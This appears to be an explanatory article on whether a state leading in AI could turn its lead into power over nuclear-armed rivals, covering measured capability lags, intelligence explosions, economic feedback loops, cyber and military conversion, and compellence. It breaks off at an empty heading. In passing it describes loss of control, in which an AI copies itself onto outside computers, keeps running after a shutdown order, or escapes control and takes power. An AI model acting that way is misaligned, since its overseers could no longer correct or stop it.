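# Can a state with a decisive lead in AI exploit it?

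## What is a decisive AI lead, and what would it mean to exploit one?

A decisive AI lead is a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) that rival states cannot close before the leading state could use it against them. Officials, strategists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a lead would also give that state power over its rivals. The dispute mostly concerns the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. The leader is the state with the most capable AI, and the followers are the states behind it. The window is the calendar time between when the leader reaches a capability and when a follower does.

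Two levels of capability recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of when either will arrive vary widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey whose respondents gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few think it is already here. The step from AGI to ASI might be short if there is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of research. A follower only months behind could then be very far behind in capability.

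### Lead, advantage and gain

Talk of "winning" AI conflates three things that don't always occur together. A capability lead means only that one state's AI systems outperform everyone else's. A strategic advantage means that the state can defeat or coerce rivals who resist. Political gains are what it then obtains from them, such as territory, trade terms or the closure of a rival's AI programme.

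An overwhelming advantage is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". In other words, it is superiority, military or otherwise, great enough to impose one's will on all rivals. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. Bostrom treated the use of the advantage as a separate question. He asked whether its holder would form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. According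 to Grace's summary, he thought a superintelligent AI was more likely to do so than a group of humans.

New technologies usually bring capability without advantage. Grace gives the extreme case, in which the copies of one AI program might together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different parties control different copies. The American lead is somewhat similar, since it belongs to private companies. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a government that needs these companies as partners and also fights with them. In a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. To exploit these companies' lead, Washington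 would first have to secure their cooperation or take control of them.

In a dissenting note within Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. His argument applies to small groups, though, and is much weaker when the project belongs to a great power. A state that starts with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, needs only a threefold increase to match everyone else combined if the others stand still. For such a state, size is a smaller obstacle than using its output to make other governments comply.

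The American nuclear monopoly is the obvious example of a lead that brought less than its holder might have hoped, because it did not make the Soviet Union obey the United States. It lasted four years, as Drexel (2026) notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States could bomb Soviet cities without fear of nuclear retaliation, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. It is debatable whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, since it had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory and industry to Germany.

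### Deterrence and the nuclear threshold

The spread of nuclear weapons made superiority harder to use, and much of the vocabulary of the AI debate comes from nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it or by making it unlikely to succeed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of deterrence by punishment: the United States might win an all-out war with China, but it is not willing to risk the destruction of a major American city. Deterrence by denial lowers the attacker's chance of success, as when a state buries its data centres so deep that a missile strike would probably fail. In asymmetric deterrence, a weaker state deters a stronger one without matching its strength.

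Compellence is the use of threats to make another state do something or give something up. In 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba and threatened further action to make the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles there. People who speak of exploiting an AI lead mostly mean compellence, while a follower that only wants to keep what it has can rely on deterrence.

A nuclear deterrent depends on the ability to launch a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. For example, a submarine hidden at sea can fire its missiles after the enemy has destroyed every launcher on land. Counterforce is an attack on a rival's nuclear forces meant to prevent a second strike.

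These terms distinguish two grades of AI advantage. Under subnuclear dominance, the leader outclasses its rivals in everything short of nuclear war, but their nuclear deterrents remain intact. A strategic monopoly removes those deterrents as well, so rivals can no longer threaten nuclear retaliation. The difference affects what the leader could demand. A nuclear-armed state that is outmatched in cyber and conventional warfare can still threaten to destroy the leader's cities, and that threat is believable if the leader demands its surrender. The threat is much less believable over a tariff or a disputed reef, so subnuclear dominance might yield many smaller gains but never a nuclear-armed rival's surrender.

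Katzke and Futerman use the term "decisive military advantage" for a narrower concept than Bostrom's. It concerns military power over states without ASI, and it has two requirements. First, ASI must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see the danger early and interfere. Second, ASI must undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation, so even overwhelming dominance below the nuclear level would not count. Katzke and Futerman take the assumption that ASI would meet these requirements from people who favour a race, and ask what else would follow if it were true. They do not claim that ASI would meet either one.

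One of those people is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, whose essay *The Free World Must Prevail* is part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports subnuclear dominance at most. His case for the higher grade relies on a separate forecast, which may prove right, that ASI would find hidden submarines, sabotage launchers with tiny drones and build missile defences in enormous numbers.

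### Five conditions for exploitation

A state could exploit a decisive AI lead against nuclear-armed rivals only if five things were true.

1. The lead lasts long enough. If the follower catches up before the leader has turned better AI into something it can use, the window closes with nothing gained.
2. The lead yields usable means of coercion. A government cannot threaten anyone with a high test score; it needs weapons, cyber tools or economic leverage, and in sufficient quantity.
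3. Those means overcome or bypass nuclear retaliation. Overcoming it means destroying the rival's forces or intercepting its missiles. Bypassing it means pressing for gains in ways that the rival would not dare to answer with nuclear weapons.
4. Rivals do not stop the project first. They might sabotage it, which is the situation that some strategists call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), or launch a preventive attack, meaning an attack made now because they expect the balance of power to worsen later.
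5. The leader controls its AI. Loss of control is a condition in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it, for example because it has copied itself onto outside computers and keeps running after they order it to shut down.

Believers in a winnable race usually defend some of these conditions and assume the rest. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey of expert statements by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls their position the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI takes over AI research, so that even a small initial gap grows until nobody can close it. The leader applies its systems to military technology and can then neutralise its opponents with little effort. It halts all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, and its position becomes permanent. This assumes that the operators of an ASI can keep it under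 control. People who reject that assumption but accept the rest of the technical forecast hold the "extinction doctrine". Those who hold the third, the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to take over much human work without any one state prevailing over all others.

Since the conditions must all hold together, modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives every condition an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about one chance in three. These figures are only an illustration, and real estimates would be harder because some conditions work against others. A very fast intelligence explosion helps the leader pull ahead of its rivals, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control is in theory highest in that case. Similarly, as it becomes more plausible that ASI could cancel a rival's deterrent, that rival has more reason to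 attack the project before it is completed.

The leader could promise not to abuse its future strength, but its rivals would have little reason to believe it. This difficulty is called the commitment problem. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a significant risk of great-power war: the rivals do not grasp what ASI means, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required, and if rivals think they can win the race, the leader might lose it.

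### Who expects the first to arrive to win

Aschenbrenner claims that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and that a lead of mere months could be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid. In the same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Trump administration made the race official policy, and the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", as Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). On 14 September 2026, President Trump posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while rejecting calls for stronger guardrails, according to CBS News in *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He did not explain in the post what the winner would win or how.

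People who want a military advantage from AI do not always want to develop it quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote. By September 2026, according to CBS News, he was one of three prominent technology executives calling for a serious slowdown.

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, doubts that the AI race has a single finish line. He divides it into several domains, including frontier models, computing infrastructure, the spread of standards abroad and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others, and he thinks the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity in which the United States and China lead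 in different areas. Drexel calls "breakaway tech dominance" the default ambition of many American leaders and considers it unlikely to succeed, largely because Chinese laboratories are so close behind. Segal writes that superintelligence "is not a given" and advises the United States to prepare for an uncertain distribution of AI power among states and companies.

These doubts are mainly about whether a decisive lead will exist. They are less persuasive to someone who is confident of an intelligence explosion, as the doubters partly concede. Drexel allows that some predictions of self-improving AI would fit the breakaway model, though he adds that even many optimistic researchers have become sceptical of them. Segal writes that superintelligence would transform the entire strategic landscape, and that self-improving systems could widen the gap between the AI powers and everyone else.

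Other critics oppose the race because they take the prospect of a decisive advantage seriously. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win, that the winner may not be the United States, that trying to win could provoke a war, and that humans could lose control of the resulting ASI. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the head of an international hierarchy, but that an ASI that had escaped human control might take that place instead.

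## Can a lead of a few months become a lasting one?

Public measurements support Drexel's view that Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones. They put open-weight models a few months behind closed ones. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. The gap between the two types is a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States, because the most capable models are closed and American, while most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

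### How large present leads are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and found an average gap of 8 points. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

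The lag seems to be longer in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models and found a gap of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected real network would have.

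It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI had measured six to ten months during most of 2025, so its tests suggest that the followers are gaining. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities for GLM-5.3 in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI's general index moved slightly in the leader's favour between its two readings. These differences are small enough that the choice of tests could explain them.

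Neither institute's figure measures the whole gap between the United States and China. Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, while OpenAI and Google have published open-weight models. Comparisons by release date also omit unreleased models. A government that took control of its leading laboratory would get the best internal system, which could be well ahead of the best product. Outsiders don't know how far ahead it is in either country. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country has the chips to run.

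The tests may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found much the same trend on public and private tests, but concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The tests could also overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly hosted model scores lower than it should.

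Even an accurate lag measures only how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model had already reached 60. The leader's window depends on when the follower will reach 60, which can't be read from the 3.4-month lag. Similarly, AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

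### What an intelligence explosion would do to the window

A lead of four months might matter much more if AI greatly sped up AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces this idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines.

The process would work in a loop. A company uses its current model for part of its research, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for cheaper ways to train. The improvements go into the next model. That model does more of the research or does it better, so the next round brings a larger improvement or takes less time. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. It might be seconds when a model rewrites the software around itself, months when the company must train a new model, and decades when engineers must invent a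 successor to today's chipmaking machines.

Ord's main result is that the generation time limits how explosive the process can be. He describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. The speed becomes infinite only because the rounds shrink towards zero. If each round has a minimum length, only a finite number fit into four years, and capability stays finite however much each round adds.

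Ord thinks real generation times would reach such a minimum. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over the research, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and then level off near some ceiling. This does not reassure him, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, laboratories would make a decade of progress each year. He also expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

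The benefit of this to the leader is easy to overstate. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when its newest model triples the speed of its research. The follower gets the same speed-up only when it reaches the same level. The table measures progress beyond that level, in months of research at the old pace.

| Calendar months since the leader's speed-up | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
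|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The capability gap grows from 4 to 12 months of ordinary progress, then stays there because both sides are working at triple speed. The window remains four calendar months. For example, the follower reaches the leader's month 4 level in month 8. With a tenfold speed-up, the gap would be 40 months of ordinary progress, but the window would still be four calendar months.

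The leader would therefore have a much larger advantage but no more time to use it. Four months is very little for armed forces, which usually take years to absorb a new technology. The gap would also close if both sides reached the same ceiling, since the follower would get there four months after the leader. But Ord notes that an explosion could stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it, so the two sides might end at different levels.

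The window lengthens only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. More chips or greater investment could give the leader this advantage, because AI systems doing research need chips both to run on and for their experiments. Suppose the follower starts four months behind and, with fewer chips, can only double its research speed where the leader tripled it. It then reaches the leader's month-4 level in month 10 and the leader's month-8 level in month 16. The window grows from four months to six, then to eight, and keeps growing.

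Secrecy could have a similar effect. The follower keeps up its present pace partly by reading published research and studying the leader's products. If the leader stopped publishing and kept its best system to itself, and this halved the follower's pace, the follower would need eight months to reach the point where its own speed-up begins. Interfering with the follower, for example by cutting off its supply of chips, could delay it further, though the follower could also sabotage the leader.

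### Whether the loop sustains itself

The research speed in this example rises once, but an intelligence explosion would need each speed-up to lead to another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the best attempt to measure whether this is happening, suggests that it isn't yet. The paper looks for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed.

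Their test multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1.

- **The return to research** is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a company needs less computing to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the return 1.
- **The gain in capability from better algorithms** is about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency.
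- **The gain in research effort from better AI** is the proportional increase in effective research effort that one extra ECI point brings. Almost no direct evidence exists for this number.

The product exceeds 1 if the third quantity is more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself. Anthropic's best models gained 16 ECI points in that time, and its engineers estimated in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure may be lower still.

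This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, though. Cunningham and colleagues also list an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that figure in the same formula, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which would mean the loop already sustains itself. Other recent evidence would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, so each unit of effort may be bringing less progress.

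The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more per point. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period could settle the question, since a loop too weak at today's level of capability might become strong enough at a higher one. He suggests governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

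Several bottlenecks could stop an acceleration that had begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments are that important, a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would soon run short of chips for their experiments. AI also improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, so a leader might pull far ahead in these without gaining much in work that is harder to check. Local opposition could slow the leader as well. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

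These are good reasons to doubt an explosion, but a weaker process could still produce a large capability gap. In the worked example, research speed only has to triple once, and the loop could cause that without becoming self-sustaining.

### Economic routes to a lasting lead

A lead might also last because it earns the money needed to maintain it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, tries to work out when an early lead in AGI turns into lasting economic dominance. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which the gaps between leader and follower widen over time, leaving the follower less and less able to compete. On this definition, a leader's advantage is decisive if the gaps are growing, regardless of any particular test score or model release.

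The model tracks the gaps between two competing economies in AI quality, AI use and computing hardware. Some versions add a gap in capital. The gaps affect one another because better AI spreads faster through the economy, developers learn from wider use how to improve it, and the profits pay for more hardware. RAND varies how quickly investment can grow and how tightly hardware limits use, and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

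Self-improving AI is one route to dominance in the model. In a summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the report's author says that it produces "runaway divergence". The other two routes do not require AI to improve itself:

- In the **development flywheel**, the leader's AI is in wide use, which generates data from real work. The developers use the data to improve the AI, and more people then use it.
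- In the **reinvestment loop**, the leader spends its economic gains on chips and data centres that the follower can't afford.

In some of the simulations, the early lead fades because technology spreads to the follower or the leader cannot build new capacity quickly enough. In the rest, the feedback passes a critical threshold, and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why such a threshold exists. Suppose feedback adds 30 per cent a year to the leader's advantage while imitation removes 40 per cent. The gap shrinks by about a tenth each year and has almost gone after 25 years. If imitation removes only 20 per cent, the gap grows by a tenth each year and is ten times as large after 25 years. The size of the original lead doesn't affect whether the gap grows or shrinks. This is also why RAND finds that a follower gains much more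 by acting early, while the gap is small, than by trying to stop the leader later.

Both outcomes occur in the simulations, but we can't tell from them which to expect in the real world. So far, national economies show little sign of a strong economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The loop is easier to see inside the AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still provide most of the money these companies spend.

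The flywheel could also work in the follower's favour. The country with the best models may not be the one that uses AI most widely, and Kahl expects the United States and China to lead in different areas. If Chinese factories adopted AI faster than American ones, China would collect more data from real use, even with slightly worse models.

If the leader's whole economy did accelerate, a short lead in time could become a large lead in size. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, an essay on LessWrong, explores whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. One of its two arguments relies on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. If two economies follow the same path four months apart, the one ahead is about 9 per cent larger when both are growing at 30 per cent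 a year. When both are growing tenfold each year, it is more than twice as large. The essay sets aside the possibility that other countries would use military force to prevent this, which is a large omission if the follower has nuclear weapons.

### How followers catch up

All of this assumes that the follower has to repeat the leader's work, but it might be able to copy some of it. The simplest way to do so is to use open weights. AISI points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can copy and redistribute them, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model or control who uses it. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, which limits how much open weights can close the gap between the two main rivals. China's open-weight releases mainly benefit countries and companies further behind.

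A follower can still learn from a closed model through distillation. It sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The follower gets part of the benefit of the leader's research without knowing how the leader did it. The leader can ban suspicious accounts, or it can keep its best model to itself and lose customers. The flywheel and the reinvestment loop, the routes to dominance in RAND's model, both require the leader to sell its AI widely, and every sale gives rivals a chance to study it.

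Rivals can steal technology that the leader won't sell them. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of an American design that spies had passed to Moscow. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant argues that spying would not keep up with an intelligence explosion, because leaks and spying happen at a human pace. If the leader's progress became 100 times faster, ideas would not leak 100 times faster.

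That argument is persuasive for ideas that people carry in their heads, but much less so for the theft of a finished model. Stolen weights contain everything the leader's training put into them, however quickly the leader progressed. In the worked example, a theft in month 4 would immediately close a gap of 12 months of ordinary progress. The gap would stay closed if the follower had enough chips to match the leader's research speed from then on. If the follower could only double its speed while the leader tripled its own, the gap would grow by one month of ordinary progress every month, and the follower would need to steal another model to catch up again.

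Falling costs help the follower too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Running a model of a given ability also becomes cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task at advertised prices and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A country with far fewer chips can therefore reach a given level of capability not long after the leader. This is a serious problem for a leader whose advantage depends on one capability, such as a method of breaking into networks.

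Cheaper computing helps a follower less when the leader is still advancing, because the leader benefits from it too and may benefit more. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut training costs by a factor of about 2.5 each year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. A follower with far fewer chips could therefore fall further behind even if it had copied all of the leader's ideas.

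## How would a lead be turned into power over other states?

A government with a better model could use it to make its economy indispensable to other states, break into their networks, strengthen its armed forces or invent new weapons. For any of these, it would also need other things, such as power stations, trained soldiers or a way into the target's network, and its rivals would have time to respond while it got them.

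*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, addresses this step most directly. The paper assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and describes five ways it could shift power between the United States and China: faster growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and downstream political effects. Some of these could weaken the leading state, for instance if AGI damaged social cohesion at home.

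According to CNAS, AGI would bring geopolitical dominance only if it could perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. A system that designs a better missile adds little if the existing missile is already good enough. CNAS thinks converting capability into power could prove unworkable in some cases.

CNAS also divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. The leader has its best chance of exploiting its lead in the third phase, when it alone has AGI. But if AGI arrives gradually or in secret, the two governments may not know that this phase has begun. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, so it evidently doesn't assume that a Chinese lead would be impossible to counter.

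### Economic weight and control of supply

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country's stock of AI chips to become a measure of its economic power, because a country with more chips can run more AI workers and so turn capital into labour. Doing this at scale requires chip plants, data centres and electricity. RAND, whose model of economic dominance the previous section described, estimates that a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years.

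Economic dominance therefore comes slowly, even on generous assumptions about AI. In the RAND simulations where the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's, this takes about ten years on average with an intelligence explosion, and usually longer without one. The follower can act in the meantime. RAND also simulated a follower that starts restricting the leader's access to chips and infrastructure once the leader's income is five times its own. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 per cent of the cases with one. The model leaves out alliances and military force, which a desperate follower would surely consider.

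Even a hundredfold gap does not by itself give a state control over others, and RAND says explicitly that its concept makes no claim about coercive dominance. The American economy has been hundreds of times larger than North Korea's for decades, yet sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also points out that the countries with the best models will not necessarily gain the most from AI.

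Controlling supply is a quicker way to apply pressure. If other countries run their hospitals and banks on the leader's AI, the leader can threaten to switch it off within a day. This only works on states that already depend on the leader's AI, and a wary rival would avoid becoming dependent. The leader also depends on other states. The United States, for example, relies on China for batteries and rare earth minerals, including those that go into its military drones.

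### Cyber operations

Cyber operations require the least physical construction. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure. To use one, the leading state would need enough chips to run many copies of the model, detailed knowledge of the target's equipment, and a way into networks that may not be connected to the internet. The hackers who cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had first spent months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored power within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

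Advanced AI might reduce those months to days and allow attacks on hundreds of companies at once, so cyberattacks are the route most likely to be completed within a short window. The rival's best response is to prepare by using its own slightly older models to find and fix many of the same flaws, disconnecting its most important systems and practising running them manually. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two RAND researchers, propose a similar approach for the United States, called "AGI Rideout". The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could withstand a rival's lead without having to win the race.

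A cyberweapon is also hard to use as a threat. The leading state may have to prove that it can get into the rival's power grid, and the proof would show the rival where its defenses are weak. The weapon is more useful for a surprise attack in a war the leading state has already decided to fight.

### Armed forces and new weapons

Armed forces take longest to benefit from AI because they have to change how they buy equipment, train and fight. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes eight kinds of obstacle: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, manufacturing, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as his main case.

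The United States has mostly been slow to field autonomous systems. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019, and by 2024 had decided to get rid of it. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator programme, promising thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds of drones. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed badly in Ukraine.

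The armed forces must also trust the AI systems they receive. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.

Some weapons reach the front much faster. LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone copied from an Iranian design, was flying in combat less than a year after its maker won the contract. Ukraine has cut its testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. It can do this because the drones are cheap, so a failed design wastes little money, and because the alternative is losing territory. Steckler expects a total war against a peer would lower most barriers in the United States too, though by then it might be too late to build the factories and retrain the force.

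Advanced AI could shorten the time it takes to develop and field new weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues say superintelligence could speed up all future military innovation, and they compare a state that alone possessed it to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. AI could design weapons, test them in simulation, plan production lines and run the robots that build them. How much time this saves depends on the steps AI speeds up least. Suppose a new weapon takes eight years: two for design, two for testing, three for building factories and production, and one for training. If AI makes design ten times faster and testing twice as fast, but the other steps take as long as before, the total is still more than five years. If it makes every step ten times faster, the total is almost ten months.

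A four-month lead can still help when turning a model into a weapon takes ten months, because the follower has to go through the same process. If both take ten months, the leader has the weapon four months before the follower. But the follower can get it first if it absorbs the technology fast enough. If the leader takes 36 months and the follower takes 30, a follower that starts four months late will have the weapon two months before the leader. This is a real possibility for China, whose companies make over 80 per cent of the drones sold worldwide. One drone manufacturer told Steckler that components cost 100 times more when American firms have to avoid Chinese parts.

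The leader's fastest option is to improve weapons it already owns. Steckler cites a finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and one Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. The upgrade requires no new airframe or factory. The rival can respond with decoys, smoke and jamming, and China is reportedly training its soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

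Entirely new weapons would need new industries. Hendrycks and colleagues mention exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices, which would disable electronics, and a missile shield that removes an enemy's ability to strike back. The United States ordered THAAD, a much more modest missile defence system, in 1992 and first fielded it in 2008. A national shield would also need launch sites and live tests, which the rival could watch. The next section considers whether such weapons could disarm a nuclear power.

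Improving a military with AI may also fail to produce the expected result. Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and to 5,000 after it incorporated Anthropic's Claude. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that finding targets no longer limited the campaign. Steckler concludes that AI made the strikes faster and larger without leading to strategic success. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more generally that existing political and military realities limit what a state gains from smarter and faster decisions.

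### Why superiority does not by itself compel

Iran was far weaker than the United States and still did not give way. Compellence works only if the weaker state chooses to comply. That choice depends on whether it believes the threat, whether complying would harm it less than resisting, and whether it trusts that complying will end the matter.

A simplified calculation shows how these fit together. Let C be what the target loses by complying, D the damage it would suffer if the leader carried out the threat, and p the chance that the leader would do so. Let F be the loss from any further demands and q the chance that they follow. The target should comply if

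C + qF < pD.

Suppose a target state would lose 20 by complying and 60 if the leader carried out its threat, and it sees an even chance that the leader would do so. Its expected loss from resisting is 30, so it complies if it trusts the leader to demand nothing more. If it sees an even chance of further demands that would take another 40, its expected loss from complying rises to 40 and it resists.

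Superior AI raises D, and it may raise p if the leader can carry out its threats with little loss to itself. But it also makes the leader harder to trust. The leader's most valuable demand would probably be that the rival close its AI programme, and a rival that agreed would be less able to refuse later demands. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korea has cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons.

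The leader could offer guarantees, or make smaller demands that leave the rival able to defend itself. The rival might settle a fishing dispute or grant a trade concession on the leader's terms. The more a demand would secure the leader's position permanently, the more reason the rival has to fight over it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

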